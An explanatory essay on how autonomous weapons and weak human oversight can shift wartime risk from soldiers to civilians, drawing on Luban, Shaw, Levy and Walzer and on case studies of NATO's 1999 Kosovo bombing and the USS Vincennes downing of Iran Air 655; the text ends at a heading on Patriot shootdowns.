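# How autonomous weapons with weak human oversight can shift the risks of war from soldiers to civilians

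## What risk transfer means and how autonomy can cause it

Risk transfer in war means choosing a weapon or tactic that puts one's own forces in less danger, and civilians in more, than a feasible alternative would. The concern predates autonomous weapons. The sociologist Martin Shaw based his theory of "risk-transfer war" on how Western states fought in the 1990s, and armed drones raised a similar worry. The same concern now applies to weapons that select and attack targets after a person activates them, and to software that proposes targets faster than people can check them. Both can keep soldiers out of danger. Whether they put civilians in more danger depends on how an armed force uses them and what it would have done otherwise.

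### Unequal risk and transferred risk

Risk shifts from soldiers to civilians only if civilians end up worse off than they would have been under another option open to the attacker. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi fire killed only about 200 coalition fighters while Iraq lost tens of thousands, as the legal philosopher David Luban notes in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011). That gap alone does not mean that risk moved to civilians. Suppose an air force replaces a crewed bomber with a remotely piloted drone that carries the same bomb, and the drone's operators make the same checks before release. The pilot is safer, and people near the target face the same danger as before. Civilians would be worse off if the operators checked less or struck in places a pilot would have avoided.

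Luban gives this comparison a form. An army enters a city where enemy fighters live among civilians. It can go from house to house and hold fire when civilians are present (close engagement), or destroy buildings from afar with artillery, aircraft or drones (distant engagement). Each tactic carries a risk to civilians, C, and a risk to soldiers, S. The risk transfer ratio is then:

(C distant − C close) ÷ (S close − S distant)

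In words, it is the danger added to civilians for each unit of danger that soldiers avoid.

Luban gives the example of Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, which also gave any Germans the chance to come out shooting. Luban supposes that the warning raised Richards's chance of injury from zero to one half if the cellar held soldiers, and that without it any civilians inside would have been killed or injured. If a cellar was as likely to hold civilians as soldiers, staying silent would have added twice as much risk to civilians as it removed from Richards.

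Luban acknowledges that armies can rarely calculate such ratios. They matter to him because he holds that a soldier's life and a civilian's are worth the same, whichever side the civilian belongs to, so a ratio above one is never acceptable. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin disagree. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and that a state may rank his safety above that of enemy civilians outside its control. Luban replies that the danger to those civilians comes from the soldiers' own fire, and that the duty to protect bystanders from one's own violence does not depend on their nationality.

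He also warns that "offloading" risk, which suggests cowardice, and "braving" it, which suggests heroism, each assume an answer about how much danger soldiers ought to accept. The term "risk transfer" is best understood as describing who gained safety and who lost it. The alternatives also include going around the building or leaving it alone.

### Autonomous weapons and the people who watch them

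Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains how in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares these readings with a stored target profile, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

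A weapon can fit this definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines do, as do close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. A missile that only steers itself, or locks on to a target a person has chosen, does not fit. The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition and expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) find this too broad for most purposes because it covers everything from landmines to missile-armed drones and, on a literal reading, a chatbot that picks out foreigners online and sends them propaganda. Their criticism is fair, because readers can infer little about the danger to civilians from the word "autonomous" unless they also know what the weapon may attack and for how long.

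A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the order to attack to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood et al., 2026) suggests that people handing their judgement over to a machine may be more of a problem with these systems than with autonomous weapons, which bring the risks of acting without human input.

Specialists usually sort oversight by the operator's place in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to attacking it. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, uses the standard terms:

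- In the loop: a person approves each attack in real time.
- On the loop: the weapon attacks by itself, and a person stands by who can stop it.
- Out of the loop: no operator takes part once the weapon is on its way.

A weapon with a person on the loop is still autonomous, because it will attack unless someone intervenes. A decision-support system keeps a person in the loop, at least formally.

That person may have little control over the weapon. Leveringhaus grants that the chance to override a supervised weapon may in reality be "vanishingly small". One reason is lack of time. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* says the Russian S-400 air defence system can reportedly engage more than 36 targets at once, and raises the question of whether anyone can meaningfully supervise it. An operator with one minute for 36 engagements would have less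 than two seconds for each. The operator may also lack information. If the screen shows only the machine's conclusion, the operator has nothing to check it against, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked, makes approval even more likely. Even an operator who sees the mistake may lack the authority to call off the attack.

Oversight is weak when a person, whether in the loop or on it, lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Even a person with real control may use it badly. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference that people in the loop were arguably responsible for some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars, having planned them meticulously with software that worked exactly as instructed.

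### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought, places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only what is military. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage". Precautions require attackers to verify the target, choose the means that will hurt civilians least, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and stop if the target turns out to be civilian.

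In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction when they say, as they often do, that autonomous weapons breach it because they cannot reliably tell who is protected. The ICRC is clear that the duties bind the humans who plan, order or carry out an attack, and that these people cannot transfer their duties to a machine. Since they do not know which strike the weapon will make, they must judge beforehand every strike it could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

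The treaty calls for "feasible" precautions but is vague about how much danger the attacker must accept. Luban explains that the word cannot mean everything technology allows, however many soldiers die, nor can it mean that the slightest extra danger excuses a commander from checking. The drafters left a wide range open between those extremes, presumably because governments never agreed on how to fill it. The law lets commanders count the safety of their own troops as a military advantage and weigh it against harm to civilians. Luban infers a ceiling of one additional civilian death for each soldier saved, though this limit is not explicit in the treaty. A weapon without a crew changes the calculation because a commander who declines to take a second look can no longer argue that it would have endangered a pilot.

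### Four ways autonomy can raise the risk to civilians

Autonomy can shift risk to civilians by reducing how much is checked before a strike. A patrol that walks up to a house may hear children inside, but a weapon that works from a target profile registers only what the profile contains. Circumstances can also change between activation and strike. In an example from the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a civilian bus carries soldiers for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon hits it. A tank or a warship is military by its nature, which is why the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to targets of that kind. According to the ICRC, armed forces now typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where civilians are absent, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. Autonomy removes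 little checking under those conditions, but it would remove much more in a town, against vehicles and buildings whose status depends on who is using them that day.

Autonomy can let armies attack more often by reducing the danger to crews and the work required of analysts. Conroy points to commercial drones with AI functions, which poorer armies and non-state groups can afford, in Ukraine, Syria, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar. Leveringhaus hypothesizes that commanders who trust a precise weapon will use it over crowded cities, where accidents are bound to happen. Even if he is wrong, more attacks can put more civilians at risk.

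Autonomous weapons may lower the threshold for using force, because governments lose support when their soldiers die and this restrains them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* refers to studies suggesting that states are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can establish this, since nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to see whether the superpowers would have fought. An increase in wars would also not show that the additional wars were unjust. He thinks small covert strikes are a more likely result, because a stealthy weapon that needs no radio link could destroy an installation abroad with little public scrutiny. If the government would never have sent soldiers on that mission, the weapon exposes people living nearby to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Luban sees a related problem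 in treating public dislike of casualties as a military reason, because the less willing a public is to accept its soldiers' deaths, the more civilians its army could claim a right to kill.

Fighters who cannot reach the soldiers attacking them may attack civilians instead. E-International Relations cites the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who argued in 2002 that the lopsided power of Western forces itself creates the conditions for more terrorism. The victims may be civilians of the state using autonomous weapons, so a weapon that makes its troops safer can also make its cities less safe. Kahn's argument describes a motive for attacking civilians, but it does not excuse such attacks or establish how often fighters react this way.

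### Why a machine might spare civilians

A soldier at a checkpoint sees a car coming fast and has seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb or a family. If he waits and is wrong, he dies. A machine in his place has no life to protect and no fear or anger. Its commander can set it to let the car come closer, watch it for longer and hold fire until the threat is clear, because the only loss from waiting too long may be the machine.

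According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the primary ethical argument for these weapons is that their potential precision and reliability could reduce humanitarian harm. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, warns in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that ill-informed restrictions could put more lives at risk. Conroy agrees that machines could comply with the law better than people do, but she doubts whether states will pay for the testing and the detailed, current picture of civilian life that this would require.

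Experience in Afghanistan supports part of the case. From 2009, the international force there changed its planning to take more account of civilians, for instance by establishing what normal daily activity looked like in an area. The American research organisation CNA (2018) judged from the available data that civilian casualties fell without apparently harming the mission. People made these improvements through planning and patience, without using autonomous weapons.

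The main difficulty with this argument is that the freedom to wait comes from having no crew in danger, which a remotely piloted drone already offers. The ICRC likewise calls the protection of one's own forces "not unique to autonomous weapon systems". Heller (2023) names precision, speed and force protection as the advantages that drive states to develop autonomous weapons, and speed conflicts with waiting. Waiting can also endanger soldiers when the weapon guards a barracks, so its commander may set it to fire early.

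### Illustration: harm per attack and total harm

The figures below are invented. Expected civilian deaths equal the number of attacks multiplied by the average number of deaths per attack.

| Choice | Attacks | Civilian deaths per attack | Civilian deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old weapon | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| New weapon, many more attacks | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| New weapon, same number of attacks | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

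Suppose an air force makes 100 attacks with crewed aircraft and kills an average of 0.5 civilians per attack, or 50 in total. It then switches to an autonomous weapon that kills an average of 0.1 civilians per attack. Because each attack is now cheap and endangers no pilot, the air force makes 1,000 attacks and kills 100 civilians, twice as many as before. To keep the total at 50, the weapon would have to kill an average of only 0.05 civilians per attack.

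If the air force had kept to 100 attacks, the better weapon would have saved 40 lives. Instead, it chose to carry out 900 more attacks, which the better weapon did not require and which caused 90 of the 100 deaths. This calculation leaves out what the extra attacks achieved. If they shortened the war, they may have prevented civilian deaths elsewhere, but anyone who claims this needs evidence about the war, because the weapon's accuracy is not enough to show it.

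## Kosovo, 1999: pilots out of reach and civilians below

From 24 March to 9 June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, to stop Serbian forces from attacking and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. NATO sent in no ground troops until the Yugoslav government had given way. For part of the campaign, its aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) to avoid Yugoslav air defences. By NATO's figures, they flew 38,400 sorties and released 23,614 bombs and missiles. Yugoslav fire killed no members of NATO's forces.

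Human Rights Watch (2000) found in *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* that the bombing killed between 488 and 527 civilians in ninety incidents, although NATO used a higher share of precision-guided weapons than in any earlier major conflict. Twelve of the incidents caused about two thirds of the deaths. When Human Rights Watch announced the count, its director, Kenneth Roth, said that NATO's targeting had too often exposed civilians to "unacceptable risks".

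Kosovo is the standard example of an air force that removed nearly all danger from its own side. The aircraft had crews and people chose the targets, so it is not a case of autonomous weapons, but critics of the campaign raised questions that also apply to drones and to weapons with no operator.

### The Djakovica convoy

The worst error came on 14 April, on the roads around Djakovica in western Kosovo. A committee later reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute.

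At about 10:30 the pilot of an F-16 fighter saw fires moving south-east from one village to the next. He concluded that Yugoslav soldiers and special police were burning Albanians out of their homes. Near the freshest fire he spotted three dark green vehicles of the same shape that looked to him like troop carriers. He bombed the first at about 11:10, passed on the coordinates and left to refuel. A second F-16 arrived, and its pilot saw large vehicles beside a group of buildings and dropped a bomb at 11:48.

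Meanwhile a third aircraft had found a much longer column on the main road out of Djakovica. At 12:16 the attackers confirmed it as a Yugoslav army convoy, and three minutes later they began to bomb it. Two Jaguar aircraft joined in and missed. The first F-16 came back and dropped three more bombs between 12:35 and 12:45.

Refugees were travelling on the road. The Yugoslav government described a column of more than 1,000 people, mostly women, children and old people, in cars and carts and on tractors. The attacks killed 70 to 75 people and injured about 100.

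According to NATO, the pilots identified the vehicles with the naked eye, and from that height the vehicles' size, shape, colour, spacing and earlier speed all suggested a military convoy. The cockpit video showed what looked like tractors, so the aircraft had recorded better evidence than the pilots acted on. Most of the F-16s carried one person, who had to identify the target while flying the aircraft. NATO also had reports of Serbian forces using civilian vehicles, so a pilot who recognised a tractor might still have thought it was military. The later crews probably expected a military target because the first pilot had already reported one.

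At about 12:40 somebody pointed out that Serbian forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 13:00, nearly two hours after the first bomb, an order came to suspend the attacks until someone could verify the target. One source alleges that a British pilot had warned that the column consisted of tractors and civilians, and that a controller told the F-16 pilot to attack anyway. The committee found nothing to confirm this.

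NATO first denied responsibility and then accepted it. General Wesley Clark, its supreme commander in Europe, said that afterwards "we got to be very, very cautious" about hitting anything that moved on the roads. Another officer said that the air commander, General Michael Short, told crews not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. Human Rights Watch noted that the date of this instruction was unclear, and took the change as a sign that NATO knew its precautions had been insufficient. Short later said publicly that NATO also relaxed the 15,000-foot minimum, letting the airborne controllers who looked for targets fly as low as about 5,000 feet and strike aircraft as low as about 8,000. This brought some crews closer to Yugoslav air defences so that they could see more clearly what was on the road.

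### What the prosecutor's committee concluded about altitude

Critics accused NATO of fighting a "zero casualty" war from heights at which its pilots could not tell soldiers from civilians. The ICTY committee replied that there is "nothing inherently unlawful" about flying above the reach of enemy air defences. Commanders still had to take practicable measures to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The minimum altitude of 15,000 feet may have prevented crews from checking a target by eye, but the committee thought modern technology had let them meet this duty in "the vast majority of cases".

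It was more critical about Djakovica. It thought that the crews could have benefited from "lower altitude scrutiny of the target at an early stage", but that neither they nor their commanders had been reckless enough to face criminal charges. It recommended that the prosecutor not investigate any of the incidents it had reviewed.

The committee worked entirely from documents, never visited Yugoslavia and relied heavily on NATO's press statements. Amnesty International examined the same campaign and found that NATO had failed to take necessary precautions at Djakovica and at the village of Koriša, where another attack killed dozens of displaced Albanians. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, that her office had more experienced experts and perhaps more information than Amnesty, and that it needed evidence that could prove a case in court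 beyond reasonable doubt. Given that standard, the two findings are compatible, because an air force can take too few precautions without anyone in it having committed a crime that a prosecutor could prove.

The committee listed several unresolved questions about proportionality, including how much danger a commander must accept for his own forces in order to spare civilians. It left this to the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", but admitted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably judge it differently.

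### Would flying lower have saved civilians?

The attack at Djakovica is the best evidence that flying lower would have saved civilians. It accounted for about one in seven of the civilians that NATO killed, and a pilot at a lower height might have recognised the tractors. But even this evidence is incomplete, because the video had already captured the tractors from the pilots' actual height, and a careful look at the screen might have been enough. A pilot flying within range of guns and missiles would also have had to watch for them while he studied the road.

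Altitude explains less about other well-known incidents. On 7 May NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. A pilot flying lower would have hit the same building, because American officials had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav procurement agency. Their databases did not contain the embassy's correct location, and no one who might have known that location reviewed the target.

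On 12 April a NATO crew bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, as a passenger train was crossing. At least ten people died. Clark said that the pilot had released the weapon from many miles away, was watching a five-inch screen and saw the train less than a second before impact. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied the footage, calculated that the crew had more time, though the committee thought it was probably still less than seven or eight seconds. Distance and a small screen may well have contributed to the first hit. But the crew then attacked the bridge again, and the second bomb also struck the train. The committee could not agree on whether the second attack was reckless.

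NATO may have traded civilian safety for pilot safety more directly when it bombed Serbian state television in Belgrade on 23 April, killing between 10 and 17 people. NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty that they gave no specific warning because doing so would have endangered the pilots. The evidence is mixed here too. Western journalists' employers had reportedly told them to stay away, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, blamed Yugoslav officials for leaving staff in a building they knew was a target.

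Altitude therefore probably contributed to one of the deadliest attacks, but nobody can attribute all 500 deaths to it. Whether civilians as a group would have been safer without the high-altitude bombing depends on what NATO did instead. It could have flown lower from the start, held fire more often, invaded on the ground or stayed out. An invasion would have put soldiers close enough to see who was on the road, but it would also have brought artillery and street fighting. Staying out would have left Albanian civilians without help against Serbian forces, who killed about 12,000 of them.

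### Shaw's theory of risk-transfer war

Martin Shaw saw Kosovo as the extreme case of a general pattern. His *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004) traces the pattern to Vietnam, after which Western leaders came to see televised deaths as the main political risk of going to war. In *Globality, War, Revolution* (2005), an interview with Alan Johnson, Shaw said that Western governments therefore looked for ways to destroy an enemy's power without endangering their own troops, and implicitly accepted that civilians would face greater risks than those troops did.

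Shaw's account of how they fight has five elements:

- Western forces aim their firepower mainly at enemy fighters. This reverses a long trend in which civilians made up more and more of the dead.
- Local allies do as much of the ground fighting as possible, as the Kosovo Liberation Army did in 1999.
- Planners accept that their forces will repeatedly kill small groups of civilians by mistake.
- Governments manage the news so that these deaths do not cost them public support.
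- They tolerate indirect deaths, from disease or flight, more readily than direct ones, because responsibility is harder to establish.

Shaw calls the third element a militarism of "small massacres". Most kill a handful of people, and some kill 50 to 100. The largest he lists, the bombing of a Baghdad air raid shelter in 1991, killed around 400. These massacres are accidents in the sense that nobody intends a particular one. Shaw argues that they are also predictable, because planners know that an air force will make errors if it bombs from a great height or distance to protect its crews. He concludes that the transfer of risk is "deliberate and systematic".

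He supports the theory with estimates of the dead, which he offers only as orders of magnitude:

| War | Western military killed by the enemy | Enemy military killed | Civilians killed directly by Western forces | Civilian deaths caused indirectly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 20,000–56,000 | 3,500 | 60,000–111,000 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | few |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | thousands or tens of thousands | 1,000–10,000 | 3,200 by January 2002 |
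| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 9,200 | 3,750–9,900 | thousands |

In each war, Western forces killed at least ten times as many civilians as they lost soldiers to the enemy. In the first three months of the Afghan campaign, the enemy killed one American, a CIA officer, while bombing killed at least 1,000 civilians. Counts of direct deaths may still reveal little about a war. Most of the civilians who died in the Gulf War died because bombing had wrecked the infrastructure their health depended on, and the altitude at which pilots flew had little to do with those deaths.

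Shaw's table compares the deaths of soldiers and civilians but does not compare tactics, so it is good evidence of who died and weaker evidence of why. He says that bombing from a distance endangers civilians more than "other possible means" would, but he does not estimate how many civilians those other means would have killed. He also grants that these campaigns killed far fewer civilians than the American wars in Korea and Vietnam. Western bombing had become safer for both civilians and aircrews since those wars.

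The Iraq war was harder to reconcile with the theory, because it had killed more than 2,000 American soldiers by October 2005. Shaw told Johnson that Washington was still trying to follow the pattern by shifting the danger to Iraqi forces. Over the previous year or so, insurgents had killed more Iraqi police than American troops.

### Levy's way of measuring the transfer

The Israeli political scientist Yagil Levy, in *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, accepts that armies shift risk to civilians but criticises Shaw's account as too static. Shaw treats the reluctance to lose soldiers as more or less constant, which makes it hard to explain why an army protects civilians better in one month than in another. Levy also doubts that anyone can compare casualty ratios between wars with different goals and terrain.

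In Levy's theory, states form a "death hierarchy", which ranks how much they value the lives of their soldiers, their own civilians and enemy civilians. The ranking changes with public support for using force and public willingness to lose soldiers. If people support the war but will not accept military deaths, leaders shift the risk to enemy civilians. If support for force is also low, leaders may avoid fighting and leave their own civilians less protected. Levy classes Kosovo as a strategic transfer of risk, because leaders ruled out ground troops. In a tactical transfer, troops go in but use heavy fire to protect themselves.

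To detect a transfer, Levy compares several ratios within the same theatre and then checks them against what the troops did. In an article for Good Authority he applied this to two Israeli ground operations in Gaza, using the Israeli military's own counts, which are lower than those of the UN:

| | 2008–09 | 2014 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Israeli soldiers killed in the ground operation | 9 | 44 |
| Gazan civilians killed | 295 | 761 |
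| Gazan fighters killed | 709 | 936 |
| Civilians killed per Israeli soldier killed | 33 | 17 |
| Fighters killed per Israeli soldier killed | 79 | 21 |
| Civilians killed per fighter killed | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Levy thinks it is misleading to judge how much risk Israel shifted to civilians in 2014 only by the number of civilians killed per soldier killed. That ratio suggests Israel shifted less risk than before, but its troops had orders to destroy tunnels under crowded districts, so more of them died however careful they were. The last row suggests Israel shifted more risk, because its troops killed twice as many civilians for each fighter they killed as they had before.

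Fighting in crowded districts could also raise that last figure even if the army took just as much care, so the ratios need support from other evidence. Levy draws on evidence of the army's conduct. A soldier told the Israeli group Breaking the Silence that, once the army had warned residents to leave, troops were allowed to shoot anyone they saw within about 200 metres. *Why Should We Study Fatality Ratio?* (2016), a conference paper on the Gaza wars, adds a ratio between the two sides' civilian deaths and recommends weighing different agencies' counts, since the agencies disagree about who is a civilian.

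The method is less useful for Kosovo because NATO had no combat deaths there, which leaves two of the ratios without meaning. Shaw's estimates give about 0.5 civilians killed for each Yugoslav soldier killed, against 0.06 to 0.18 in the Gulf. By that measure, Kosovo was more dangerous for civilians relative to soldiers, even though it was the war with the fewest deaths. Levy's warning about comparing unlike wars applies here too.

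### How much danger soldiers owe civilians

Casualty figures cannot settle how much danger a soldier ought to accept for a civilian's sake. The main positions differ on whether there is any objection to a commander taking a crew out of danger when doing so does not increase the danger to civilians.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer starts from the doctrine of double effect, which permits an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians if the attacker does not intend their deaths and the good achieved outweighs them. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he argues that merely not intending the deaths is "too easy". He says attackers must also try to reduce them, even if soldiers have to accept some risk to do so. He admits that this risk has a limit but finds it hard to say where it lies, so he settles for a civilian's right to "due care". Shaw replies that such a loose standard made sense when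 soldiers were risking their lives in large numbers, but that Western forces in Kosovo and Afghanistan came nowhere near any reasonable limit on risk.

Walzer has no reason to object to crews being safer, because he asks soldiers to take risks only when this protects someone. He still demands care, and safer crews can meet that demand more easily. The crews over Djakovica could have waited for someone to check the video without putting themselves in more danger.

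Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, who regard a soldier as a citizen in uniform, would require soldiers to accept much less risk. Kasher and Yadlin (2016) argue that when terrorists operate from within a population that is not directly involved in terrorism, the terrorists are responsible for the civilians who die as a result. Walzer (2016) describes their position as allowing "zero" additional risk, meaning that morality cannot require soldiers to accept any danger beyond what the military situation already involves. Kasher and Yadlin would not object to removing the crew if this caused no additional harm to civilians, and would often accept it even if it caused some.

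In 2009, the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit joined Walzer in answering Kasher and Yadlin. In a passage quoted in *Ghosts of Gaza*, Margalit and Walzer call the priority for "our" soldiers over "their" civilians "wrong and dangerous" because it erodes the distinction between people who fight and people who do not. Kasher and Yadlin had argued that a state owes less to civilians in territory outside its effective control. Margalit and Walzer answer that an army never has effective control of a place it is attacking, or it would not need to attack. They imagine that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seizes Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. Israel would have lost control of Manara, but few people would say that Israeli soldiers owed the residents less care.

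Margalit and Walzer, quoted in Rocker's *Bombing civilians* (2009), propose that a state fight among the other side's civilians as carefully as if they were its own citizens. They later explained to critics that they do not expect a state to give foreigners the health care or policing it gives its citizens. Under this rule, a commander may remove the crew if he would use the same tactic over his own people. The test for Djakovica is whether NATO, after the same look from 15,000 feet, would have bombed a column on an Italian road while hostile troops burned Italian villages nearby.

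Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher, argues that anyone who orders another person to pursue a good end must, other things being equal, not expose that person to lethal risks that do nothing to achieve it. If a drone can do the job as well, sending a pilot is wrong. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". He sees a duty to protect the crew when civilians are no worse off for it. When they are worse off, other things are no longer equal, and the principle does not settle what to do. The principle also does not extend to removing people from the decision. Strawser told UConn Today, in *Zeroing in on Drones*, that a morally responsible human agent has to be involved, and that he was worried about drones that could lock on to a target without one.

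Paul Kahn's objection is the only one that still applies in full when civilians are just as safe as before, because it concerns the killing of enemy soldiers. On the view he examines, soldiers who have done nothing wrong may kill one another in war because each poses a danger to the other. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, Kahn argues that this justification weakens when only one side is in danger, and that war must then become policing, with different rules of engagement and institutions.

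A good reply is that soldiers may also kill in defence of others. The men burning villages in Kosovo posed little danger to NATO's pilots but a great deal to the villagers. Defending the villagers, however, moves NATO closer to the policing standard Kahn has in mind. Police officers may shoot a gunman to save his victims, but they may not bomb a crowded road because he might be on it. By that standard, NATO should not have attacked the column outside Djakovica before establishing who was in it.

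## Air defence errors: Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns and Flight PS752

Air defence crews have mistaken airliners and friendly jets for attackers, much as NATO pilots over Djakovica mistook people on the ground for soldiers. Crews may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire, so armed forces automated much of air defence decades ago. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the Aegis system on American warships, the US Army's Patriot missiles and the Phalanx gun can all, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human.

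Misclassification can happen in three ways:

- The machine is wrong and the person agrees with it, as when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003.
- The machine is right and the person misreads it, as on the American cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988.
- Both work from a bad input, as near Tehran in 2020, when a badly aligned launcher showed an airliner coming from the wrong direction.

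A remedy for one of these faults can make another worse, because the sailors on the Vincennes trusted their computer too little and the soldiers at the Patriot battery trusted theirs too much. Only the Patriot cases involved automatic engagement. The Vincennes's captain decided to fire its missiles, and an operator fired the ones that hit Flight PS752 near Tehran.

### The Vincennes: a correct record and a mistaken crew

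In 1988 the US Navy was protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. On the morning of 3 July, the USS Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

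Aegis combines a radar with computers that can track many aircraft at once, and it recorded the radar's measurements on tape. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these tapes with the crew's testimony. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to work it out from the aircraft's movements and the codes its transponder sent in reply to radio queries. Any aircraft can use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II.

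| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Also Mode II, code 1100, which the Navy linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Veering out of the corridor to attack |

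The military code may have come from an aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas airport. One operator had aimed his transponder query there as the airliner took off, and the equipment kept it on the airport for almost 90 seconds instead of moving it with the airliner. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far at the time. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large display. The error was mostly human, but the design of the equipment contributed to it.

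The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the man who made most of them had a readout at his console that showed a climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously made new information fit that belief. Fogarty thought he might also have confused the aircraft's range with its altitude. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout directly in front of him, and the large display could not show altitude as it changed. One supervisor clearly remembered a figure of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

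The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly struck an American frigate, the Stark, the year before, and commanders had since received clearer authority to fire first. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners.

Even so, other people judged the aircraft correctly. An officer on the Vincennes saw it climbing and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. Two men on the Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, recalled identifying it as a regular passenger service. The captain of the Sides decided it was no threat, based on its path, its lack of radar emissions, what an F-14 could do to a ship and how earlier flights had behaved. He was not fighting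 gunboats at the time, which probably made it easier to think clearly.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide, because he was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. His crew sent repeated radio warnings, but the airline pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

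Senior officers disagreed about whether the false reports changed the outcome. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought a single report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the ship already presumed the aircraft was hostile and it was still approaching without answering. Crowe's explanation is hard to reconcile with the judgement of the captain of the Sides, who also could not identify the aircraft with certainty but saw it climbing and left it alone. If Crowe was right, better data would not have saved the passengers unless the crew had also not presumed from the start that the aircraft was hostile.

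Crist issued a letter of censure to the air warfare adviser, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew it on Crowe's recommendation, and the Navy disciplined no one. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. He had first announced that the aircraft was diving outside its usual corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, investigators would have had much less evidence against the crew's account. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the ship in Iranian territorial waters, although its crew had told the airliner that the ship was in international waters. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, according to The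 Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents.

### Patriot: a fighter jet labelled as a missile

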